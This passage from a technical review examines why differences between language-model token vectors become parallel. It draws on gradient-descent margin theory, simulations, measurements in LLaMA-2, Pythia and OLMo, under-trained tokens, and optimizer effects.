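The four products on the right are equal, so they cancel. The difference between "man" and "woman" is then perpendicular to the difference between "king" and "queen", and the theory no longer predicts parallel differences.

Having several followers per context doesn't by itself prevent this, because the result depends on which tokens share contexts. Zhao and colleagues prove that the output vectors are still equidistant if every possible set of $k$ tokens is the support of some context. With four tokens and $k = 2$, that means adding two contexts to the original four, one that allows only "man" and "queen" and one that allows only "king" and "woman". Gender differences are parallel in the original example because it lacks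 these two contexts.

A large language model cannot fully reach the equidistant arrangement, because a space of $d$ dimensions has room for at most $d+1$ equidistant points and vocabularies are many times larger. There was still no theory for the case with fewer dimensions than tokens. Unequal token frequencies also distort the arrangement, but this distortion depends on how common the tokens are, not on their meaning.

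### Which patterns come first

The argument so far covers only the end of training. Zhao and Thrampoulidis (2025), in *On the Geometry of Semantics in Next-token Prediction*, study the order in which the patterns in $\tilde S$ appear. In their example of sentences about organisms, the strongest pattern separates animals from plants, and the next separates mammals from other animals.

They replace the cross-entropy with the squared distance between $WH$ and $\tilde S$, which makes the patterns train independently. If the vectors start small and in step with the patterns, the strength $s$ of a pattern in the model obeys

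$$\frac{ds}{dt} = 2s\,(\sigma - s) .$$

At first $s$ grows exponentially at rate $2\sigma$, and later it levels off at $\sigma$. For each pattern, $s$ therefore stays near zero for a time roughly proportional to $1/\sigma$ and then rises quite suddenly, so patterns with larger singular values appear first.

In the four-token example, difference vectors can be nearly parallel for part of training even though their limit is far from parallel. With one shared context per one-token context, gender and royalty have strength $\sqrt3$ and the third pattern has strength 1. If all three start at 0.001, the cosine between the gender differences rises from 0 to 0.85 at time 2.1, when the model has learned much of gender and little of the third pattern. The cosine then falls, passing 0.40 at time 4, and settles at 0.27. If all three start at a millionth instead, the cosine exceeds 0.99 before it falls.

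Zhao and Thrampoulidis prove the ordering only for the squared loss, which they describe as an approximation to the cross-entropy near an initialization at zero. They note that the patterns influence one another under the cross-entropy, where they observed the same order in small models but did not prove it. The squared loss also has a finite target, so nothing diverges and zero probabilities have no special role.

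When every context has one continuation and the tokens are balanced, all singular values are equal, so no pattern is learned before the others and the ordering cannot help.

### Structure before the limit

In *Structure Before Collapse*, Zhao and colleagues looked for semantic structure in this situation. They trained transformers on three artificial languages in which each context has one correct next token, the only token the model predicts. In the first two languages, a unique identifier makes contexts distinct. They measured the context vectors, not the output vectors. At each stage of training, they took the inner products of all pairs of context vectors and correlated them with two idealized tables. One table counts the hidden attributes that two contexts share, and the other records only whether they have the same label.

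The simplest language has two colours and four shapes, which give eight labels for 800 contexts. A context such as "768 dark_red small_circle" always leads to the token "red_circle". The model never sees the general categories in its input, only variants such as dark or light red. After 30 passes through the data, contexts that shared a colour or a shape had similar vectors, and in some models the correlation with the table of shared attributes came close to 1. By 10,000 passes this structure had weakened and the vectors had moved towards the label-only arrangement. The largest models, with eight layers and 64 dimensions, showed the strongest early structure and later moved furthest towards the label-only arrangement, so a shortage of dimensions does not explain the early structure. The early structure also persisted in a check that left out pairs of contexts with the same label.

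The second language imitates simple sentences. The subject and the verb each belong to one of ten hidden classes, and the two classes together determine which objects can follow. Some verb classes are much more common than others. The early rise and later decline appeared again, although the final arrangement was less regular. In the third language, the position of the deciding word depends on a tree structure that brackets mark in the text. The semantic structure peaked later in this language, and traces of it were still visible at the end, especially in models with only 8 or 16 dimensions.

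To explain this, the paper uses a model without attention or layers, in which the context vector is the sum of trainable vectors for the tokens in the context, rescaled to length 1. If predictions start out balanced, context vectors start out nearly uncorrelated with the output vectors, and each label has more than one context, then the first step of gradient descent changes the inner products between contexts in the direction of the shared attributes. The paper also proves that if training reaches a global minimum, the result is the label-only arrangement. This requires the rescaling, since without it the model settles in a semantic arrangement.

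The update formula shows that the early structure comes from tokens that recur across contexts. Each context occurs once and has one label, but its tokens also appear in contexts with other labels. The token "dark_red" appears in contexts with four different labels, all of them red, so the first step moves its vector towards the average of the four red output vectors. The vector for "light_red" moves the same way, so contexts with the two shades become more alike even if they have no token in common. Free context vectors cannot show this effect, because no two contexts share a parameter.

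The same step should also align the difference vectors between output tokens. Each output vector moves towards the average of its own 100 contexts, which is roughly a colour part plus a shape part plus the leftover identifiers. Subtracting "blue_circle" from "red_circle" cancels the shape part. If the token vectors start perpendicular and equally long, and the variants are equally common, the step changes the red-minus-blue difference in nearly the same direction for circles and squares, with a cosine of about 0.97. Parallel differences would then be a feature of the early and middle part of training, whereas Theorem 5 implies that the differences become exactly parallel only in the limit.

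How far this applies to language models is uncertain. The experiments used up to 10,000 passes through small data sets, while language models train mostly on new text. Ordinary training data also includes many short contexts with several different next tokens, and Zhao and colleagues leave open whether these contexts help establish semantic structure or are too few to matter.

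## Simulations and small models with known statistics

To check a prediction about the limit of training, researchers must know the supports exactly and train until the loss has almost reached its lower bound. Neither is practical with a full corpus, so they use small data sets whose probabilities they choose or calculate from counts.

### Random concepts and masked contexts

Jiang and colleagues simulated their own model of text. For each run, they drew a random graph of dependencies among three to seven yes-or-no concepts. The probability that a concept takes the value 1, given the concepts it depends on, was a random number between 0.3 and 0.7. A sample from the graph is a string of digits such as 101, and each possible string counts as one token. To make a context, they hid a random selection of the digits, for example turning 101 into 1?1. The model's task was to predict the full string.

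The model consisted of two lookup tables, one with a trainable vector for each token and the other with a trainable vector for each masked string. The tables did not encode the fact that 1?1 and 1?0 share a digit, so any regularity in the vectors had to come from training. Jiang and colleagues used the cross-entropy loss and stochastic gradient descent, with batches of 100 and a learning rate of 0.1. Adam gave similar results. The vectors had as many dimensions as there were concepts.

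When training covered every possible mask, the difference vectors for each concept were nearly parallel. The last column of the table compares output differences with context differences, whose cosine should also tend to 1 by Theorem 5.

| Concepts | Tokens | Contexts | Output differences | Context differences | Output with context |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 8 | 27 | 0.972 | 0.982 | 0.980 |
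| 4 | 16 | 81 | 0.975 | 0.971 | 0.973 |
| 5 | 32 | 243 | 0.988 | 0.981 | 0.984 |
| 6 | 64 | 729 | 0.997 | 0.985 | 0.990 |
| 7 | 128 | 2,187 | 0.995 | 0.972 | 0.981 |

With seven concepts, the cosines rose rapidly as the loss fell. Difference vectors for different concepts were nearly perpendicular, even when the graph made the concepts dependent. With three concepts, the mean cosine was 0.972, but some runs must have ended below 0.9. The standard error of 0.006 over 100 runs implies a standard deviation of about 0.06 across runs, which is too large for every run to have ended between 0.9 and the maximum of 1.

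The random probabilities are good evidence against the explanation from matching log-odds. If gender depends on royalty, its probabilities for royal and common tokens are drawn independently, so half of the time they fall on opposite sides of 1/2. In a context that specifies neither concept, the female token is then more likely in one pair and the male token in the other. The two pairs' log-odds have opposite signs, yet their difference vectors still align closely.

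The same design gives the zeros an unusually strong influence. A concept's odds, given the concepts it depends on, never exceed 7 to 3, which requires an inner product of only 0.85. Ordinary text has many positive ratios in the hundreds or thousands, which would make the finite part larger. The design also produces many zeros, because a token is possible in a context only if it agrees with every visible digit. Only 30% of token–context combinations are possible with three concepts, and 6% with seven. Every context has zeros except the one in which all digits are hidden.

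### Changing the contexts and the vocabulary

In the three-concept example of Jiang and colleagues, the difference between 110 and 100 became parallel to the difference between 010 and 000 only when training covered a larger set of contexts. The support matrix suggests why. The context 11? allows 110 but excludes 100, 010 and 000, so it enlarges the first difference without a comparable effect on the second. The context ?1? allows 110 and 010 but excludes 100 and 000, so it moves both differences in the same direction.

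A simulation does not need to include every context to produce this result. Ten concepts have 1,024 possible masks and 59,049 contexts. The average cosine for output differences was 0.974 with at most 50 randomly chosen masks and 0.957 with at most 100. The standard errors were 0.009, so the drop may be due to chance. The corresponding averages for context differences were 0.946 and 0.915.

Removing tokens did more damage. Real vocabularies lack words for many combinations of concepts, so Jiang and colleagues gave some strings zero probability and trained on an incomplete set of contexts.

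| Concepts | Output differences | Context differences | Output with context |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.951 | 0.777 | 0.855 |
| 12 | 0.896 | 0.551 | 0.696 |

They offer two possible reasons for the weaker context vectors. Training may have been too short for a problem that grows exponentially with the number of concepts, or the new zeros may have disturbed the alignment. The second reason is plausible. If English had no word for "queen", a royal context would imply a male token, and changing a context from male to female would also rule out royalty. Context differences for gender would then also involve other concepts, to varying degrees. These runs don't show which reason is right, because the model also had more to learn in the larger problem.

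### The dimension of the simulated vectors

With seven concepts, the simulation fits 128 tokens into seven dimensions. Theorem 5 assumes a mutually perpendicular start, which would require at least 66 dimensions here, and the theory of free context vectors would require 127. The simulations therefore show alignment under conditions that neither result covers.

When training includes every mask, the number of concepts is also the smallest dimension in which all the zeros can be approached. For each concept, one context must rank every token with the value 1 above every token with the value 0, which means that a hyperplane separates the two groups. Seven hyperplanes must therefore divide the space into 128 regions, one for each token, which is impossible in fewer than seven dimensions.

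The choice of dimension may account for part of the alignment. For two concepts and all their masks, the theory of free context vectors predicts a limiting cosine of 0.27 between the two gender differences in three or more dimensions, because the solution includes a third pattern besides gender and royalty. That arrangement is impossible in two dimensions, where the four tokens must form a convex quadrilateral with the gender differences as opposite sides. These sides need not be parallel, so the angle between them still depends on training.

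If the context vectors were fixed and all perpendicular, the margin solution would give the output differences for one concept an average cosine of 0.42 when there are three concepts and 0.16 when there are seven. The average falls because two output pairs that differ from each other in one other concept share half of the contexts that matter to each, and every further disagreement halves this share. The measured cosines of 0.97 and above must therefore come from how training arranges the context vectors, from the small dimension, or from both.

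Jiang and colleagues only tried reducing the dimension. This slightly weakened the alignment, both with seven concepts and all contexts and with ten concepts and incomplete data. A run with seven concepts in 128 or more dimensions would be more informative because it would leave room for the additional patterns that theory predicts.

### Runs compared with a computed limit

For the example with five words and three fixed context vectors in a plane, Thrampoulidis solved the margin problem separately and compared the solution with the trained vectors. The word probabilities were random, with an entropy of 0.881. Gradient descent brought the loss close to this entropy, while the output matrix grew and turned towards the direction of the margin solution. The matrix's finite part approached the solution of the log-odds equations.

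In the larger run, with 50 contexts in 60 dimensions, the output matrix was compared with the margin direction both before and after subtracting the predicted finite part. Making both comparisons distinguishes a wrong direction from a correct one that the finite part still obscures. The results agreed with the theory on both measures. However, the supports were random sets of six tokens out of ten, so no two pairs of tokens differed in a common concept. The experiment therefore supports the theorem about the limit but does not test whether difference vectors become parallel.

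Zhao and colleagues ran a similar test with free context vectors, using ten tokens, 95 contexts and ten dimensions. Stochastic gradient descent brought the loss to within about 0.0001 of the entropy, which was 1.04. The vectors grew, the finite part of the logits stayed near its predicted value, and the cosines among output vectors and among context vectors came to match the predicted pattern.

For these data, the centred support matrix happened to be the exact solution of the margin problem, so this run could not test how well the matrix approximates the solution in other cases. The training also used weight decay of 0.00001. This is close to the setting of the theorem, in which the penalty on length shrinks to zero, but it leaves open whether gradient descent without any penalty reaches the same solution.

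### Small transformers

In a transformer, contexts share parameters, so the network may be unable to place their vectors freely. Zhao and colleagues trained transformers on three small data sets, two of them from TinyStories, a collection of stories in simple English. They used AdamW, a version of Adam with weight decay, instead of plain gradient descent.

| Data | Tokens | Distinct contexts | Layers | Dimension | Final distance from entropy |
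|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-written sentences | 30 | 16 | 4 | 128 | about 0.0001 |
| Simplified TinyStories | 104 | about 400 | 4 | 128 | about 0.0001 |
| 100 unaltered stories | 128 | about 100,000 | 12 | 256 | about 0.001 |

(For the hand-written sentences they report an entropy of 1.66, which cannot be right if each context has three followers, as they state. The entropy of three outcomes is at most $\ln 3 \approx 1.10$.)

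Zhao and colleagues built the second data set from the most frequent five-word contexts in the stories. They replaced words in these contexts with synonyms to produce new contexts with identical supports, which created many opportunities for subspace collapse. After training, they compared the cosines among the transformer's vectors with those from a model with free context vectors trained on the same data, the computed margin solution, and the centred support matrix. All four patterns were very similar. Contexts with the same support had almost the same direction, and the finite part of the logits approached the log-odds in the data.

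The patterns also made linguistic sense. The contexts "boy named Timmy. Timmy" and "kid called Lilly. She" had similar vectors, because similar words follow them. Verbs such as "go", "eat" and "sing" had similar output vectors, as did adjectives such as "clever" and "furry".

The final pattern appeared early in training, which fits Zhao and Thrampoulidis's later observation that small models learn the strongest patterns in the support matrix first.

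To measure the match, Zhao and colleagues essentially correlated one table of cosines with another. The score rose towards 1 during training. But a correlation ignores the overall level and spread of the cosines, and it is a poor guide to whether difference vectors are parallel. Suppose four output vectors of length 1 have these cosines:

| Pairs of tokens | First case | Second case |
|---|---|---|
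| man–woman, king–queen | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| man–king, woman–queen | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| man–queen, woman–king | 0.3 | 0.4 |

The two gender differences are exactly parallel in the first case but have a cosine of 0.5 in the second, although the two tables are highly correlated. Zhao and colleagues did not measure difference vectors, so their transformer results support the theory's account of which tokens and contexts become similar, but support its account of parallel differences only indirectly.

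The 12-layer model provides weaker evidence about output vectors. Solving the margin problem for 100,000 contexts would have taken too much computation, so the learned vectors could be compared only with the centred support matrix. The published comparison covers 100 contexts, ten for each of ten supports with more than two tokens. These are probably not typical of the data, because an average entropy of 0.31 corresponds to a choice among only 1.4 equally likely tokens. The vectors for these contexts matched the expected pattern. Zhao and colleagues left out the corresponding picture for output vectors because it had no noticeable structure.

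The approximation by free context vectors begins to fail in other runs. On the simplified stories, the loss of a network of 20 plain layers without attention came only within about 0.01 of the entropy, although the network had about eight times as many parameters as the four-layer transformer. It reproduced the coarse pattern but not the finer one. An eight-layer transformer trained to predict single characters after contexts of one to 16 characters gave similar vectors to contexts with the same ending, even when different characters could follow them. The theory does not predict this, and Zhao and colleagues leave open whether the network was too small or the optimization got stuck.

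They also reduced the dimension to 64, below the minimum their theorem allows, for the 104 tokens of the simplified stories. The loss approached the entropy more slowly, but the context vectors ended in a fairly similar arrangement. This suggests that the theorem's dimension requirement is stricter than necessary, at least for context vectors.

### What replacing the zeros would test

The gradient-descent explanation depends on zero probabilities, which masking a digit-string creates. None of the simulations by Jiang and colleagues includes a control that replaces these zeros with small positive probabilities. The theory predicts different outcomes depending on how the zeros are replaced.

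One option is to make the contexts slightly unreliable. Suppose concepts are independent, both genders are equally common, and a context that indicates "female" is wrong 1% of the time. The log-odds of the female token are then $\ln 99 \approx 4.6$ for every pair, royal or common. Finite output vectors with exactly parallel differences can match these odds. Cosines that stayed high in such a run would show that alignment is possible without zeros, but the equal odds would be enough to explain the alignment.

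The alternative is to spread a little probability evenly over the vocabulary, as label smoothing does. The alignment should then level off below 1, as in the smoothed four-token example, and more smoothing should lower it further. Both the control and the original simulation would need many more dimensions than concepts to isolate the effect of the zero probabilities, because with few dimensions the difference vectors could stay nearly parallel in either case.

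## Measurements in trained language models

Nobody knows exactly which tokens can follow which contexts in a released language model, so researchers can only measure how the trained vectors are arranged and compare that with what the theory predicts. Jiang and colleagues did this for the 7-billion-parameter version of LLaMA-2, whose vectors have 4,096 dimensions.

### Difference vectors in LLaMA-2

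They used Park and colleagues' lists of token pairs for 27 concepts, compiled from a standard set of word analogies. Most of the concepts are grammatical, with pairs such as "accept" and "accepts" or "album" and "albums". Others contrast male with female words, countries with their capitals, or words in two languages ("année" and "año"). Difference vectors for the same concept had clearly positive cosines on average, though lower than in the simulations, and those for different concepts were nearly perpendicular.

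The second half of this result is weak evidence, because the cosines between independent random vectors in 4,096 dimensions have mean zero and a standard deviation of 1/64 (about 0.016). Lee and colleagues similarly warn that whitening, a change of coordinates that evens out the spread of the vectors, can make even random vectors nearly orthogonal. Some of the 27 concepts also cannot all be perpendicular to one another. Six of them link pairs among the four forms of a verb ("add", "adds", "adding", "added"), and for any one verb the six differences fit into three dimensions.

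Difference vectors within a concept are less likely to align by chance, except where pairs share a token. One concept links things to their colours, as in "ant" and "black". If the list includes another black animal, the two difference vectors share the vector for "black" and would have a cosine of about 0.5 even if all the token vectors were random.

An experiment with image models shows why an untrained network is a useful control. *Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models* (2026) reports average similarities of about 0.53 to 0.55 within concepts and 0.09 to 0.12 across concepts in trained encoders. A randomly initialized encoder also showed more similarity within concepts than across them, though its similarity across concepts was higher, at 0.32. A random network can produce this pattern because it maps similar inputs to similar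 vectors. Context vectors can therefore show the pattern before training, but output vectors do not, because they start out independent of one another.

### Context differences compared with output differences

Theorem 5 also predicts that changing a concept in the context moves the context vector in the same direction as the concept's output difference. To test this, Jiang and colleagues took up to 150 sentences in each of four language pairs from OPUS Books, a collection of translated books. For each pair, they averaged the differences between the context vectors of a sentence and its translation, and compared this average with the average output difference for each of the 27 concepts. The French–Spanish context difference was most similar to the output differences for French–Spanish and related language concepts, and had little similarity to those for unrelated ones.

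Averaging makes such a match look much stronger than it is for single sentences. If each of 150 context differences has a cosine of 0.1 with some direction and is otherwise random, their average has a cosine of about 0.78 with that direction. The comparison also used absolute values, so a match with the wrong sign would have counted as a success.

The second test used Winograd sentences, which come in pairs that differ in a word or two, such as "The man couldn't lift his son because he was so weak" and the same sentence with "heavy". Jiang and colleagues compared the difference between the two context vectors with the difference between the output vectors of the two words. (Their description swaps the terms for the two kinds of vector, but this seems to be what they did.)

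| Context and output differences | Average cosine | Highest cosine |
|---|---|---|
| from the same sentence pair | 0.042 | 0.161 |
| from different sentence pairs | 0.011 | 0.081 |

A cosine of 0.042 corresponds to an angle of 87.6 degrees, whereas the theorem's limit is zero degrees. The effect is probably not chance, since the average for matching pairs is almost four times the average for other pairs. The vectors are also not independent random directions, because if they were, a value of 0.081 would lie more than five standard deviations from zero.

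The best match between the Winograd sentences and the 27 concepts had a cosine of 0.311. It was between the male–female concept and a sentence pair that ends in "a very charming woman" and "a very charming baby". The next two matched the small–big concept with "wide" and "narrow", and with "short" and "tall". These are the three best matches out of all combinations, so they are poor evidence of how well a typical combination matches.

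Jiang and colleagues conclude that the partial alignment "strongly" validates their theoretical insights. They attribute the low cosines to the complexity of language, and add that an abstract concept may need more than one dimension. But a positive inner product is weak support for the theory, because it follows from the model's predictions:

$$(w_a - w_b)\cdot(h_1 - h_0) = \log\frac{q_1(a)}{q_1(b)} - \log\frac{q_0(a)}{q_0(b)} .$$

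The left side is positive whenever $a$ is more likely relative to $b$ after the first context than after the second. Any competent model assigns higher probability to Spanish words after Spanish text and to French words after French text. Similarly, a model may assign higher probability to "weak" when that word has just appeared, because words recur in text. Matching differences would therefore align better than non-matching ones however the model was trained. Theorem 5 also implies that the cosine should approach 1, but in LLaMA-2 it is far below 1 for single pairs of sentences.

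### When the structure forms

Some developers publish checkpoints, copies of a model saved during training, which researchers can use to see when the output vectors become organized. He, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Read Out*, followed the output vectors of three Pythia models and OLMo-2-7B through 32 checkpoints each. In Pythia, the vectors reorganized most between about 0.4% and 1.1% of the way through training. In the same period, a linear classifier became able to tell from an output vector whether a word belonged to a category such as animals.

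The context vectors developed faster than the output vectors. After 1,000 steps, Pythia-1B still gave "is" a higher probability than "are" after "The keys to the cabinet". When He and colleagues combined the same context vector with the finished model's output vectors, "are" had the higher probability. The context vector already encoded that the subject was plural, but the difference between the output vectors for "are" and "is" did not yet point in the right direction. This pattern roughly fits the proofs in which context vectors stay fixed while output vectors are trained, although in Pythia both kept changing.

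*Vocabulary embeddings organize linguistic structure early in language model training* (Papadimitriou and Prince, 2025) compared distances between word vectors with human ratings of word similarity, using 339 checkpoints of Pythia-12B and OLMo-7B. The correlation neared its final level within 10,000 steps, about 7% of Pythia's training. The main analysis concerned input vectors, but output vectors behaved similarly. In the last 85% of training, the words that changed most were rare and often technical, and they moved closer to their own inflected forms.

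This early start fits the theory that models learn the strongest patterns in the support matrix first. It is weaker evidence about the slow convergence of directions, because categories and similarities can stabilize without difference vectors becoming parallel.

The arrangement also seems to depend little on a model's size or design. *Shared Global and Local Geometry of Language Model Embeddings* (2025) reports that the cosines between output vectors correlate strongly across Llama 3 models of different sizes, while those between input vectors do not. In small OLMo models, *Disentangling Geometry, Performance, and Training in Language Models* (2026) found that the activation function and the placement of normalization layers barely affected the overall geometry of the output vectors. The similarity may well come from shared data or a shared training procedure, but these comparisons do not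 separate the two.

The random starting values that remain after training limit how closely differences between output vectors can align. Lopardo and colleagues measured a cosine of 0.21 between Pythia-1B's output vectors at the start and end of training, and 0.38 for OLMo-7B after 50,000 steps. Suppose two difference vectors each have the same cosine with their own starting values, those starting values are unrelated, and training adds the same vector to both. The cosine between them is then one minus the square of the measured cosine, or 0.96 for Pythia-1B and 0.86 for OLMo-7B. The real limit is probably lower, because part of what training adds is the same for all output vectors and cancels in the differences.

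### Frequency in the training data

*On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, by Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025), examines why some factual relations have a linear form in a model and others do not. For each relation, such as which instrument a musician plays, the researchers used eight examples to fit a linear map plus a constant shift from the model's middle-layer vector for the subject ("Miles Davis") to the context vector that predicts the object ("trumpet"). They then used the map to edit the subject's vector and measured how often this changed the prediction to a chosen other object, a success rate they call causality.

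They also counted how often each subject and object appeared together in OLMo's training data, at eight points between 41 billion and 2 trillion tokens. Causality correlated with this count at 0.82, compared with 0.66 for the count of the subject alone and 0.59 for the object alone. Causality was nearly always over 0.9 when a relation's average count was above a threshold of about 1,000 joint occurrences in OLMo-7B, 2,000 in GPT-J and 4,000 in OLMo-1B. It did not matter whether a relation reached the threshold early or late in training.

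Accuracy and linearity mostly rose together, but a model can answer well without this kind of linear map. OLMo-7B, for example, named the right constellation for a star 84% of the time with a causality of only 44%. These stars and constellations had appeared together about 21 times on average.

Merullo and colleagues present their result as complementing the theory of Jiang and colleagues, which does not explain why only some concepts become linear. The gradient-descent account predicts that counts matter, because the diverging part for a context grows with the number of times the model has trained on it. But this growth is logarithmic and has no threshold, and matching log-odds also depends on counts, since it requires enough examples to learn the odds. Merullo and colleagues measure maps between layers, so their result is only indirect evidence about differences between output vectors.

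### Tokens that never occur

Some tokens in a model's vocabulary never appear in its training data, usually because the developers built the vocabulary from different text. They offer a natural test of what zero probabilities do. The target for such a token is zero in every context, so its update contains only the term that pushes it away from context vectors:

$$w_y \;\leftarrow\; w_y - \eta \sum_j \pi_j\, q_j(y)\, h_j .$$

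Take two such tokens, $a$ and $b$. With infinitely small steps, the squared distance between their vectors changes at the rate

$$\frac{d}{dt}\lVert w_a - w_b\rVert^2 = -2\sum_j \pi_j\,\bigl(q_j(a)-q_j(b)\bigr)\,(w_a-w_b)\cdot h_j .$$

As with the impossible tokens in the "he" and "she" example, the token with the higher logit always has the higher probability, so the distance between the two vectors can never grow. Gradient descent pushes both vectors away from the context vectors and draws them together, whatever text the tokens stand for. This holds even if the context vectors change during training. The explanation from matching log-odds makes no prediction here, because these tokens have no positive probabilities to match.

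Land and Bartolo (2024), in *Fishing for Magikarp*, used this effect to find under-trained tokens, such as " SolidGoldMagikarp" in the GPT-2 vocabulary, which can make a model behave erratically. They averaged the output vectors of tokens known to be unused and measured how close every other output vector was to the direction of that average. In OLMo v1.7, this measure and two related ones closely tracked how often tokens occurred in training, over ten orders of magnitude. When they prompted the model to repeat each of 49,575 tokens, it gave 191 of them a probability below 1% every time. Of those 191, 175 were among the 2% of tokens ranked as most likely to be under-trained.

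Part of the direction in which rare tokens move is visible in GPT-2. The last normalization layer adds the same learned vector to every context vector, which lowers the logit, in every context, of any token whose output vector has a negative inner product with that learned vector. *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel* (2026) shows that tokens with long output vectors tend to have more strongly negative inner products with the learned vector, and that many of these tokens are rare or never occur. GPT-2 uses the same table for input and output embeddings, but a token that never occurs gets no gradient as an input, so the update above still describes how its vector changes.

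Weight decay complicates the test. At a decay rate of $\lambda$ per step, a never-seen token's vector stops moving when

$$\lambda\, w_y = -\eta \sum_j \pi_j\, q_j(y)\, h_j .$$

With weight decay, the vectors of all never-seen tokens converge to a single finite point, and no vector diverges. Land and Bartolo found that developers apply weight decay differently. OLMo v1 was trained without it on the embeddings, OLMo v1.7 was trained with it, and Pythia's developers applied it only to weights in use. Land and Bartolo describe their output-vector measure as a heuristic based on a working hypothesis about training.

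Later studies have used cleaner references. *MUTANT* (2025) describes adding dummy tokens to the vocabulary before training, so their count is certainly zero. *How Many Bytes Has a BPE Model Seen?* (2026) uses the padding rows of the embedding table, which correspond to no token.

These tokens support the claim that zeros shape output vectors and that tokens with the same row in the support matrix move together. They do not show that zeros make difference vectors parallel, though they can give that false impression. If the second token of every pair in a list never occurred, all the difference vectors would have nearly the same endpoint, which alone produces cosines of around 0.5.

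### Does real training reach the regime of the theorems?

The theorem for many contexts describes training whose loss approaches the entropy. Most long contexts in a real corpus occur only once, so the entropy is close to zero, and a model could reach it only by predicting nearly every token of its training text with certainty. In *Disentangling Geometry, Performance, and Training in Language Models*, an OLMo model with 28 million parameters had a loss of 5.04, which corresponds to a typical probability of 0.6% for the correct token. Larger models have much lower losses, but the loss cannot come close to zero when most of the training text is new to the model. The theorems also assume that training returns to the same contexts endlessly.

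The zeros can have had a substantial effect even when the loss is far above the entropy. Suppose a model with 50,000 tokens spreads 99% of the probability evenly over 100 plausible ones. The other 49,900 share the remaining 1%, so their logits are about 10.8 lower on average. In the earlier example with "he" and "she", a gap of that size gave a cosine above 0.99. The same gap would give a lower cosine on real text, because the plausible tokens also differ widely in probability, which makes the finite part larger. Still, the probabilities of excluded tokens are a better measure of how far the diverging part has grown than the total loss is.

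Weight decay limits that growth. For one vector and one context vector of length 1, with the exponential loss, the gap $g$ stops growing when $e^{-g} = (\lambda/\eta)\,g$. This happens at a gap of about 7.2 when $\lambda/\eta = 10^{-4}$ and about 11.4 when $\lambda/\eta = 10^{-6}$. Weight decay also erases what remains of the random initialization, so it could make difference vectors more parallel than plain gradient descent would in the same time. Well-aligned difference vectors in a model trained with weight decay therefore cannot simply count as evidence for the theorems about gradient descent without weight decay.

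### A measurement that would separate the explanations

Most of the observations so far fit both explanations. If two pairs have equal odds wherever both can occur, both explanations predict similar difference vectors, so a test to distinguish the explanations needs pairs with unequal odds. It should include some pairs whose members often occur in contexts that allow only one of the two, such as "She is a", and some whose members rarely do.

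| Pairs | Matching log-odds predicts | Zeros under gradient descent predict |
|---|---|---|
| Equal odds | aligned | aligned |
| Unequal odds, many excluding contexts | poorly aligned | aligned, and more so as training continues |
| Unequal odds, few excluding contexts | poorly aligned | poorly aligned for a long time |

OLMo and Pythia are suitable for this test because their checkpoints and training data are public. Researchers could count the tokens that follow short contexts in the data, sort the pairs of one concept into the three groups, and track the cosines across checkpoints. They would have to leave out pairs that share a token and compare tokens of similar frequency, since rarer tokens may keep more of their random initialization.

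A second version uses predictions instead of cosines and tests the equivalent condition that the log-odds of one pair are a fixed multiple of those of the other. Researchers could check this separately in contexts that allow both pairs and in contexts where one pair is practically impossible. A fixed multiple in the second group would have to come from how training and the network generalize from other contexts.

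Even a clear result in the second row of the table would not show which part of training caused it, because the public models were trained with Adam-type optimizers, most of them with weight decay, and share parameters across contexts. To separate these influences, researchers have to train models that differ in only one of them.

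## Training runs with other optimizers or centred output vectors

Developers train most language models with Adam or newer optimizers, whereas the proofs about alignment assume plain gradient descent. For each entry of the output matrix, with gradient $g$, Adam keeps two running averages,

$$m \leftarrow \beta_1 m + (1-\beta_1)\,g, \qquad v \leftarrow \beta_2 v + (1-\beta_2)\,g^2 ,$$

and changes the entry by $-\eta\, m/(\sqrt{v}+\epsilon)$. An entry whose gradients have been small therefore moves further for the same gradient. The stability constant $\epsilon$, usually $10^{-8}$, prevents division by zero. If the averages include only the current step and $\epsilon$ is zero, each entry moves by exactly $\eta$ against the sign of its gradient. This simpler method is sign descent.

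### Margins under other norms

*Implicit bias of Normalized Steepest Descent in Multiclass Classification* (Fan, Schmidt and Thrampoulidis, 2025) extends the max-margin theory to such methods. It uses the softmax loss with fixed context vectors, and assumes that each context has one correct next token and that some set of output vectors ranks the correct token first in every context. Each method still widens the smallest gap between the correct token's logit and any other token's logit, relative to the size of the output matrix, but the norm used to measure that size depends on the method.

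| Method | Size of the output matrix |
|---|---|
| Gradient descent | square root of the sum of squared entries |
| Sign descent, and Adam with $\epsilon = 0$ | largest absolute entry |
| Spectral descent | largest singular value |

Spectral descent sets all nonzero singular values of the gradient to 1 before each step. The optimizer Muon is a variant of it, so it should favour a similar margin, although the theorem is about spectral descent itself. The theorem also has little bearing on the output vectors of models trained with Muon, because standard implementations use Muon only for the hidden layers and AdamW for the output layer, as Ma, Luo and colleagues point out in *MuonIO* (2026).

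These margins converge faster than the one for gradient descent. With suitably decreasing step sizes, the shortfall from the best margin shrinks roughly like $1/\sqrt{t}$ for sign and spectral descent and like $1/t^{1/3}$ for Adam, compared with $1/\log t$ for gradient descent. Gradient descent takes smaller steps as the gradient vanishes, while the size of sign descent's steps is set by the schedule alone.

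Once the gradients are small compared with $\epsilon$, Adam's denominator is nearly constant and the method behaves like gradient descent with momentum. In experiments, Fan and colleagues saw Adam approach the largest-entry margin first and then shift towards the Euclidean one, but they consider the time this takes unrealistic in practice. Measurements by Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk suggest that the shift would also take unrealistically long in language models, because the average $v$ for token vectors was about $2\times10^{-9}$, and its square root is about 4,500 times the usual $\epsilon$.

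### Many best directions instead of one

In the earlier worked example, the contexts "She is a" and "He is a" have vectors $(1,0,0)$ and $(0,1,0)$. For a single pair of tokens, the difference vector $(a,b,c)$ needs a positive $a$ and a negative $b$. A nonzero $c$ increases the Euclidean norm without changing the pair's logit difference in either context, so $(1,-1,0)$ is the only best direction under that norm. Under the largest-entry norm, every vector $(1,-1,c)$ with $c$ between −1 and 1 is equally good, because the third entry doesn't increase the norm until its absolute value exceeds 1.

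This invalidates the argument that all pairs must align because they solve the same margin problem. One pair could point along $(1,-1,1)$ and another along $(1,-1,-1)$, with a cosine of 1/3. The same problem arises with the spectral norm. If two difference vectors form the rows of a matrix, the rows $(\tfrac12,-\tfrac12,\tfrac1{\sqrt2})$ and $(\tfrac12,-\tfrac12,-\tfrac1{\sqrt2})$ are perpendicular but achieve the same margin as two copies of $(\tfrac12,-\tfrac12,0)$.

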